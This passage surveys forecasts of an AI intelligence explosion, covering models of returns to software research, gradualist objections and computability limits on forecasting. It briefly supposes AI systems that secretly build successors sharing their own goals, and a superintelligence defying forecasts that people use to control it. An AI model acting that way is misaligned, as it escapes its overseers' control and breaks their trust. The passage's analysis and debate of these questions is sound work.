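Incompleteness limits every system in the sequence T(0), T(1), T(2) and so on, but Gödel's theorems don't determine how fast a machine moves from one system to the next. A machine that added one axiom a century would pass through the same systems in the same order as one that added a million a second. Even a machine that had added an axiom every second since the Big Bang would have added fewer than 10¹⁸, so it wouldn't have reached T(ω), which needs infinitely many. It could get there at once by adopting a general rule that supplies all the axioms, but that depends on how its programmers wrote it, and Gödel's theorems don't determine when anyone will write such a machine.

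The sequence also does not imply a sudden jump in ability. T(1) is stronger than T(0), but a machine with the extra axiom may be no better at designing computer chips or finding useful proofs. A new way of searching for proofs might help it far more, even with no new axioms.

The axioms are also easy to forecast. Anyone who knows T(0) and the rule for extending it can write down the axiom that T(50) adds to T(49) before a machine has built either. This wouldn't be true of a machine that invented axioms by a process its designers didn't understand, but incompleteness wouldn't be the reason.

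Lucas accepted in the original paper, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects", and that people would one day be able to build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mental behaviour. He denied only that one machine could simulate every piece.

AI's proofs of famous conjectures don't refute Lucas, because a proof that a computer can check is a proof in a formal system, which is what he expected machines to produce. His argument also gives no reason to expect AI progress to stall. To forecast how quickly machines will improve, a forecaster would need to know how long each round of improvement takes and how much it helps with the next one, and neither follows from Gödel's theorems.

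## The case for an explosion that can be modelled

Like Vinge, some researchers expect AI progress to speed up enormously, but they think they can calculate roughly how fast it would go. They treat an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop, like compound interest, and ask how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Most recent models borrow from economics, where people have long studied how research effort turns into better technology.

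### The premise that carries the weight

I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But this argument supports only one round of improvement. For an explosion, the new machines must also design better ones, and so on. Ord describes this further step as implicit in Good's idea, but it doesn't follow from the rest of the argument. The first ultraintelligent machine might design a successor slightly better than itself, and the successor might find nothing left to improve.

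Chalmers gave a more careful version in 2010:

1. Before long, people will build AI as intelligent as a human.
2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon after.
3. If it does, superintelligence will follow soon after that.

Chalmers added to each premise the condition that nothing gets in the way, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. Only the third premise depends on an explosion. He defended that premise with what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that each gain in intelligence yields a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

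If every machine can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, then after 25 generations the latest machine is about eleven times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also considered how the thesis might fail. A 10% gain might lead to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Improvement would never stop, but no machine would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

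Chalmers thought it more likely that the gains would grow. He pointed out that Turing's design abilities exceeded an average person's by a fairly small amount, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing comparable. The example shows that a small difference in ability can sometimes matter a great deal, but not that it will keep doing so generation after generation, as the easier discoveries run out.

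"Eleven times as intelligent" also assumes a scale of intelligence that nobody has. Chalmers noticed that his argument doesn't need one. It works with any measurable capacity, as long as having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with even more of it. The recent models use the efficiency of AI software, which researchers can at least try to measure.

The proportionality thesis doesn't determine how fast this would happen. If each generation took ten years to build, the elevenfold gain would take 250 years.

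### From Solomonoff's series to a model of returns

In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model of the explosion's timing, each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so successive doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on. The whole infinite series adds up to 4 years. The sum of such a series is its first term divided by one minus the ratio of each term to the one before, which here is 2/(1 − ½).

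The factor of one half holds only if every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. But Ord notes that keeping computing speeds rising has taken more and more labour. If the second doubling needs twice as much work as the first, researchers who think twice as fast will take just as long to achieve it, and progress won't accelerate.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a model of self-improving AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They assumed that AI does all the research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed, since factories take years to build. In the model, software becomes more efficient, so a given amount of computing can do more AI work. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

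The model turns on the returns to software research, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the simplest version, r determines how each doubling time compares with the last:

1. Doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency r times. For efficiency to double once, cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the doubling before it.
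3. After each doubling, twice as many AI researchers are at work, so they get through any given amount of effort in half the time.
4. Each doubling time is therefore the last one multiplied by 2^(1/r) × ½, which is 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is very large, 2^(1/r) is close to 1 and the factor is close to ½, so Solomonoff's example is the extreme case in which research never gets harder. The table shows what happens for smaller values of r if the first doubling takes 12 months.

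| r | Each doubling time is the last multiplied by | First five doublings, in months | Sum of all the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | About 41 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | About 110 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4 | No limit |

With r at 2, the infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so software keeps improving but at a slowing rate, even though AI does all the work. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, so a fairly small error in measuring r could lead a forecaster to predict acceleration when progress will slow, or the reverse.

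### Measuring the returns

When efficiency and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency every 8 months, efficiency doubles 1.5 times each time effort doubles, and r is 1.5.

Reliable figures for either growth rate are hard to find. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), but warned that their measures of research inputs and outputs were very imperfect. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the central estimates from this work between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges for the three fields were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07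 to 3.21, so only the last was wholly above 1.

Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, and some software advances work best with a lot of it. The transformer, the design behind most language models, improves large models much more than small ones. Some of the gains attributed to better software may therefore have come partly from more chips, and r would be lower if the stock of chips were fixed. But Chan and colleagues also give reasons to think the estimates are too low. For example, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and one brilliant AI researcher might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

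Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, adjusted the historical evidence for some of these effects. They estimated that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This gave a probability of about 60% that progress would at first accelerate. Because they gave equal weight to equal ratios within the range, the probability depends on where they put the ends of the range, and so is more a judgement than a measurement. Lowering the top from 3.6 to 2.5 would have reduced the probability to 50%.

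They also allowed for researchers getting in one another's way, by multiplying the exponent in the formula by another number. If that number is one half and r is 2, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, compared with 71% in the simple formula, and all the doublings together take about 75 months. Crowding therefore slows an explosion without changing whether there is one. That conclusion holds only if doubling the workforce always speeds up research by the same proportion, however large it already is. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because research has to be divided into useful tasks that people can do at the same time. Its author still thinks an explosion would probably follow from automating research.

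Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would happen after a company replaced each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Software progress would immediately jump to between 2 and 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. In the simulations, r falls as software approaches its maximum efficiency, which they guessed was between a million and ten million billion times its starting efficiency.

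They found a chance of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to more computing power, so three years of overall progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress. If software progress initially became eight times faster, their median estimate, and then held that pace, the first year would bring about four years of overall progress. Much of the 60% therefore comes from the initial jump and would remain even if r were slightly below 1. The chance of more than ten years of progress in one year depends much more on r staying high.

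These are large changes, but much smaller than some people had proposed without such a model. Vinge could imagine the whole transition taking a hundred hours, and Bostrom wrote in 2014 that days or weeks were plausible. Davidson and Houlden doubted that even thirty years of progress could fit into one year without a radically new approach to AI. They called their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and didn't have much confidence in the specific numbers.

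### Two revisions from 2026

Many weak researchers can't always do the work of one strong one, though the simple model assumes they can. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The usual equations imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

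Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. If only efficiency improves, AI gets through the tasks it can already do faster, but research is still held up by the tasks that people have to finish. If only capability improves, the same computing is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency.

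For capability, Tadepalli used measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. For the leading models, this length had doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns was 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Efficiency is the likelier obstacle to an explosion because its central estimate is barely above the threshold of 1.

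In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. The greatest uncertainty was how fast efficiency is improving now, since published estimates differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Better measurements of this rate could therefore improve the forecast a great deal.

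Tadepalli counts any self-sustaining acceleration as an explosion, however gentle, which is a much weaker requirement than fitting years of progress into months. With r at 1.07, the simple formula makes each doubling only about 4% shorter than the last. If the first took 12 months, the second would take about 11 and a half, and the whole series would take more than 22 years. Some of the model's accelerating runs would be this slow, so the chance of a more dramatic explosion in the model must be lower than 49%.

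The other revision makes an explosion easier to reach. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models software research as one part of a wider economy. Better software helps people in other fields do research, and their discoveries help software researchers. A richer economy also spends more on research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so returns below 1 in software alone wouldn't rule out an explosion. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, the model reached a vertical asymptote within six years.

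### The argument of September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026, brought these models to a much wider audience. Its 22 authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Eth and Davidson were also authors, so the paper is not independent support for their approach.

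The argument starts with an estimate of how many researchers AI systems could replace. AI companies measure output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that lasted up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would do the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, Chan and colleagues put the figure between 2 million and 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who do this work at the leading companies. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would need no more computing power than present ones.

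To judge how much difference so many extra researchers would make, Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse. If the companies had a tenth of their present researchers, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that adding researchers helps as much as removing them hurts. A restaurant with ten cooks would struggle if it lost nine of them, but hiring ninety more might not get dinner served any faster.

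In the second step, this workforce builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. To estimate the speed, Chan and colleagues use two numbers, each an average across Ho and Whitfill's three fields. The first, 1.40, measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. The second, 1.01, measures how much harder research gets as software improves. Their ratio, r, is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now, and what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

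The figure of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both describe models in which the figure can't exceed 1, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If it were exactly 1 and r were still 1.39, each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. A forecast of two years is about as worrying as one of a year and a half, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on which figure is used.

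It depends far more on whether anything else slows the loop down. By the end of the 17 months, efficiency would be doubling about every 12 days, but training a leading model can now take three months or more. Chan and colleagues list long training runs as one of four frictions, along with diminishing returns, tasks that are hard to automate, and limits on computing power and data. They consider the evidence on these frictions preliminary and mixed. They conclude that an explosion is possible and consistent with what is known, and they present the tenfold speed-up as what would happen if r stayed constant and no other bottleneck appeared.

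### Speed without behaviour

If r and the length of the first doubling are known, these models give the length of every later doubling. That is a forecast of the broad course of events after full automation. Such a forecast would be impossible if strong unforecastability were true. It is still very uncertain, because the published ranges for r allow anything from an explosion within a few years to a loop that slows from the start, and because r must eventually fall as software approaches its limits.

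The forecast is also narrow. Ord observes that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the amount of AI work grows, but leaves out any increase in intelligence. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their time to become more intelligent. Davidson and Houlden similarly track how much computing it would take to match an AI system's training without the better software, and don't model particular abilities. Someone who knew this amount would grow a thousandfold in a year still couldn't say whether the resulting system could design a vaccine.

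The equations also leave out the goals of AI systems. Two companies whose AI researchers are equally productive could have the same value of r and the same curve of progress, even if the systems at one do what their owners intend while those at the other secretly build successors that share their own goals. To tell the two apart, a forecaster would need the kind of evidence about goals that Bostrom and Omohundro discussed.

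Knowing the speed could still be useful. Chan and colleagues argue that governments should place auditors inside AI companies and prepare emergency plans now, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. A government could understand the reason for that advice without knowing what the systems would do, since it would have less time to respond whatever they did.

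## The case for gradual change

Most people who expect gradual change accept that AI will help to build better AI, but they doubt that the help will be large enough, or continue for long enough, to break with past trends. Progress could become much faster than it is now and still be gradual in this sense, as long as there is no sudden jump.

### Two objections from 1998

Hanson criticised both Vinge's comparisons with goldfish and his claim about speed. He thought some people were picturing a single engineer who redesigns herself to be 1% smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do the same again. If the job stays equally hard, each round takes about 1% less time than the last. If the first round takes a month, the infinite series takes 101 months, or about eight and a half years. But if the job also becomes 1% harder each time, every round takes a month, so her progress does not accelerate.

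Hanson expected intelligence to become harder to improve because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so another year of schooling eventually adds less. Average IQ scores rose a great deal but steadily during the twentieth century. Better computers made chip designers more capable for decades, but chips also became harder to design, so Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, did not accelerate.

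Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from a higher rate of growth. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and grows by 3% a year, and smarter machines raise its output at once to 110. A year later it produces 113.3, which is still growth of 3%. He allowed that larger economies might grow faster, so a jump in output might also raise the growth rate. But if so, that would have been true for thousands of years, and he saw no reason to expect more than a continuation of the historical acceleration.

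This is a good objection to the idea that one improvement would start an explosion. It is weaker against a loop in which every improvement leads to another, because the outcome then depends on whether the system improves faster than further improvements become harder to make. Researchers later tried to measure this with r, the returns to software research.

The philosopher Max More was certain that people would build human-level AI, but he doubted that it would quickly build something much smarter. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, and they haven't yet used it to raise anyone above that level. Very fast thinkers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Even a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the organisations around it. Businesses used computers for decades before their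 productivity visibly improved, because they had to reorganise their work first. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with enormous gains in intelligence that might take years, decades or centuries.

More thought a few superintelligences would change little, but he conceded that large numbers of them would bring faster change. Companies can copy AI systems cheaply, so large numbers now seem likely. His point about institutions has held up better, but it applies mainly to AI's effects on the world. A company that automates its own research needs chips and electricity from outside, but it doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to reorganise. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while most of the world changed as gradually as More expected.

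### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and questions only how fast its intelligence would grow. Many accounts of an intelligence explosion require intelligence to grow about a thousandfold. That would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, 20 years if intelligence doubled every two years, and less than 18 months in a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

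Fast growth often stops. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted world population to a curve that reached infinity in 2026. When 2026 began, the population was a little over eight billion, and the United Nations has projected that it will level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that AI's growth would be different. One is about the burden of proof. He thinks the claim that it would be is so far outside ordinary experience that it needs very strong evidence, and that showing nothing rules it out isn't enough. That seems a fair place to start, but it can't determine how much weight to give measurements such as r.

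His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one by the 2000s. Chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. AI researchers would have the same trouble, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

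The usual reply is that r already accounts for rising difficulty, because any rise during the years measured lowers the estimate. Chan and colleagues conclude from the existing estimates that diminishing returns wouldn't prevent an explosion, though they note that the data are limited. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results.

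The chip example illustrates this reply. Research effort grew eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years. By the measure used for software, r for chips was therefore about 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though ideas became much harder to find. Chips didn't set off an explosion, because people did the research and a better chip didn't add many researchers.

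Thorstad also points to physical limits. Densely packed transistors overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Such limits must eventually stop any physical quantity from growing. But if software can still become a million times more efficient, which is the low end of Davidson and Houlden's guess, an intelligence explosion could happen before software reaches its limit.

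His most interesting reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Over decades, exponential increases in computing power produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein structure modelling. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but hardly anyone would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

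However, whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad invites defenders of an intelligence explosion to find other measures that grow exponentially. One is the length of the tasks that leading models can complete, which METR tracks. But nobody knows whether a system that can handle tasks twice as long is twice as good at designing AI.

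### What Chalmers and Bostrom assumed

Thorstad uses these reasons against the two best-known philosophical defences of an explosion. Chalmers had argued that small differences in intelligence can lead to large differences in what people design, citing Turing's ability to design a computer. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but designed no computers. Turing's advantage was in design ability, and it may not have been small. The example also comes from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make.

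Bostrom's argument uses a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort spent on improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom got a vertical asymptote by also assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent needs half as much effort for the next unit.

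He supported this with the history of computing. If computing capacity doubles every 18 months while effort stays constant, the same effort adds twice as much capacity with each doubling as it did with the last. Thorstad objects that effort didn't stay constant and that computing capacity isn't intelligence.

Thorstad's first objection matters less than he suggests. Chip researchers put in eighteen times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but they added about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year. The effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, Bostrom's model would still reach infinity in a finite time. Thorstad therefore needs his second objection, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, and he has a strong case for it.

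Bostrom also suggested specific ways AI might improve quickly, such as by absorbing the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad finds this plausible but replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, which "has only taken us so far". He thinks Bostrom's suggestion that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence merely restates the hope it is meant to support.

### The slowest step

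Thorstad's remaining reason is that a single slow step can hold up a whole process, a point he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 90 of them on coding, reading and analysis, and 10 on decisions that only people can make. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, the project takes 10.9 days. If AI does it instantly, the project still takes 10 days, so no improvement in coding, reading or analysis can make the project more than ten times faster.

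Bottlenecks would make forecasting easier. Someone who knew that the human decisions took 10 days could calculate an upper limit on the speed of research without knowing how the AI worked or how intelligent it was.

But a tenfold speed-up is already drastic, and the share of work that needs people may shrink.

| Share of the work AI does instantly | Time for a 100-day project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
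| 50% | 50 days | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 days | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 day | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 2.4 hours | 1,000 times |

If AI goes from doing 90% of research work to 99%, it takes over only 9 more days of the original 100, but research becomes another ten times faster. A bottleneck could therefore make progress look gradual for years and then disappear abruptly. Tadepalli's model allows for this, because each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the human share of tasks by a fixed percentage. Chan and colleagues cite indirect evidence that fast enough automation could overcome the bottleneck created by tasks that are hard to automate.

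Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a similar problem inside AI software. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, the total cost falls only by half. Other parts of the software have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of model training more than others, which would probably cause "growth spurts". Progress would accelerate during a spurt, then slow once the parts that AI had helped less became the main cost.

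### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The most disputed bottleneck is the computing power that researchers use to test their ideas. If there is only enough to run a few experiments at a time, adding a million researchers won't help much. But better researchers might choose their experiments so well that they need fewer of them.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute between researchers and computing power. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage by which a company increases its computing per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing. If it is above 1, additional automated researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power, but if it is below 1, that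 supply limits research effort however many automated researchers there are. In the second case, an explosion would be possible only if improvements made further improvements so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could also cause one, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, well above 1. But AI models had grown enormously, so an experiment on a model near the largest size had become more expensive even though computing had become cheaper. When they counted these large experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

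Neither estimate is reliable. Each uses only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently.

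In later work, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Experiments were evidently valuable to OpenAI, but it relied on expensive human researchers. A company with almost unlimited cheap thinking from AI might run far fewer experiments and design them better. Tadepalli's simulations, 49% of which ended in an explosion, don't account for the experimental computing bottleneck.

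Revenue from better AI could also pay for more chips, which would improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software. It could keep progress accelerating over years even if a fixed supply of chips ruled out an explosion within months.

### A loop that is too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that the whole self-improvement loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, and estimates that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. He thinks AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but that real research is harder than the tests suggest. He also argues that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI merely to stay on the existing trend.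 If he is right, AI could do a large and growing share of the research while progress continued at about the same pace.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough calculation leaves a much smaller gap. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive, and they put the recent figure at around 9%. The loop would then need to be only about 1.7 times as strong, and they think it has been getting stronger. The difference between 1.7 and 10 shows how much these calculations depend on poorly measured inputs.

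Naam wrote that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration. But according to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously had in two. A doubling of pace isn't a runaway explosion, and Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. In his follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he also doubts that running huge numbers of AI agents in parallel would bring dramatic gains.

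The case for gradual change is compatible with rapid progress in AI. Naam expects progress to be incredibly rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff, though he still expects at least a year of rapid progress. On the other side, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with sceptics that present models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) has come to doubt that the explosion is the right thing to debate. In his introduction to Naam's September essay, he predicted that AI would probably soon become strongly superhuman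 in most or all respects, with or without an explosion.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that, like electricity, it will change the world about as fast as people and institutions can put it to use. In a recent note responding to Anthropic's figures on automation, Narayanan warns against equating the automation of tasks with faster progress, or faster progress with an intelligence explosion.

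Narayanan's main evidence comes from software. A year earlier, many people had expected that once AI could write nearly all the code, software output would explode and programmers would become obsolete. He says many companies have now basically reached that point, but they release software only moderately faster, they still need people, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. He predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most office jobs won't cause a discontinuity. In his view, people can give AI anything they understand well enough to specify as a task, and people will still do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to write down.

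He adds that science as a whole may not speed up when individual scientists do. By most measures, collective progress has slowed while individual researchers have become more productive, and AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and has similar ideas.

The software example is good evidence about the wider economy but weaker evidence about AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish broad capabilities, which raise economic output, from the narrow ones needed to improve AI. A company can check fairly easily whether a new algorithm runs faster, but checking whether customers are better off is much harder. AI self-improvement could therefore accelerate even if most software users noticed little difference.

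Narayanan makes an exception for a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people. He thinks the human bottleneck is good because it keeps people in control, and that closed loops are a better target for regulation than superintelligence or the amount of computing a company uses. His forecast of gradual change therefore depends partly on companies and governments choosing to keep people involved.

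### What would count against gradual change

Faster progress alone wouldn't refute this position, because companies are also adding resources. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading AI companies was growing two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The test is whether progress would still accelerate if staff and chips stopped growing.

They propose estimating this, without stopping anything, by multiplying three numbers: the returns to research, the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and the percentage by which capability rises when software becomes 1% more efficient. If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself. The data for these inputs are currently poor. Published estimates of software progress range from about 3-fold to 10-fold a year, and nobody outside the companies knows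 how much computing they use to run AI researchers. Two of the people who proposed this method wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that they didn't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A product slightly above 1 for a few months wouldn't be enough either, since growth spurts are compatible with gradual change. The strongest evidence against the position would be a long run of doublings in efficiency, each faster than the last, at a company whose staff and computing power were hardly growing. If the same systems also improved quickly at work that is hard to check, it would be difficult to argue that the acceleration was confined to a few easy parts of AI research. Even then, More's claim about institutions could still be true unless the acceleration also reached activities that depend on physical work and other people's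 consent, such as building power stations or testing new drugs.

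## Whether the limits of computation rule out forecasting

Forecasts of explosive change and of gradual change both assume that people can work out roughly what a self-improving system will do. Turing's 1936 proof about the limits of computation doesn't rule this out. He proved that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Forecasting a program that rewrites itself may seem hopeless if no method can always predict something that simple, but the proof only rules out a method that works for every program.

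### A program that defies its forecast

A program that counts to ten soon stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to zero until it reaches a negative number never does. Suppose someone claims to have written Oracle, a program that reads any program and always answers correctly whether it will stop. You could then write another program, Contrary, which works like this:

1. Contrary contains a copy of Oracle, and asks it whether Contrary will stop.
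2. If Oracle answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If Oracle answers that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops.

Either answer Oracle gives is wrong, so nobody can write Oracle. Contrary needs its own text to pass to Oracle, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains how a program can produce its own text. The program stores a template of itself as data, then inserts a copy of the template into the template itself.

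Other forecasters may find Contrary easy to predict. If Oracle is a crude program that always answers "runs forever", Contrary stops at once, as anyone who reads both programs can see. Although every forecasting program gets some program wrong, there is no single program that all forecasters get wrong.

Contrary also has to be able to work out the forecast, and its programmer has to make it do the opposite. A superintelligence could probably work out what human forecasters would predict, but it would need a reason to defy their predictions. It might have one if people were using the forecasts to control it.

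A forecast of a quantity is harder to defy than a yes-or-no forecast. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published election forecast can come true even if voters react to it, as long as they react smoothly. Suppose turnout will be 72% minus one fifth of the published figure. A forecast of 70% would lead to turnout of 58%, but a forecast of 60% would come true.

### All programs and one program

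In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost everything a program might do. He proved that if some programs have a particular property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. This result, known as Rice's theorem, applies to properties of a program's behaviour, not to the way its text is written.

For example, suppose you had a perfect test for whether a program ever prints the number 7. To find out whether a program P stops, you could write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then prints 7. The new program prints 7 only if P stops, so your test would also work as a test for whether P stops. Turing proved that no such test can work for every P.

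Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to self-improvement. For any standard of performance that some programs meet and others don't, no general procedure can decide which of an AI's possible successors would meet it, so the AI can't have a perfect test for improvements.

Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still know what a particular program will do. Consider a program that searches for positive whole numbers with xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ, where n is a whole number greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, shows that the program will never stop. Engineers can also choose programs that are easy to analyse. If every loop in a program has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, the program must stop. A self-improving AI could reject any successor it couldn't analyse, though it would reject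 some good ones as well.

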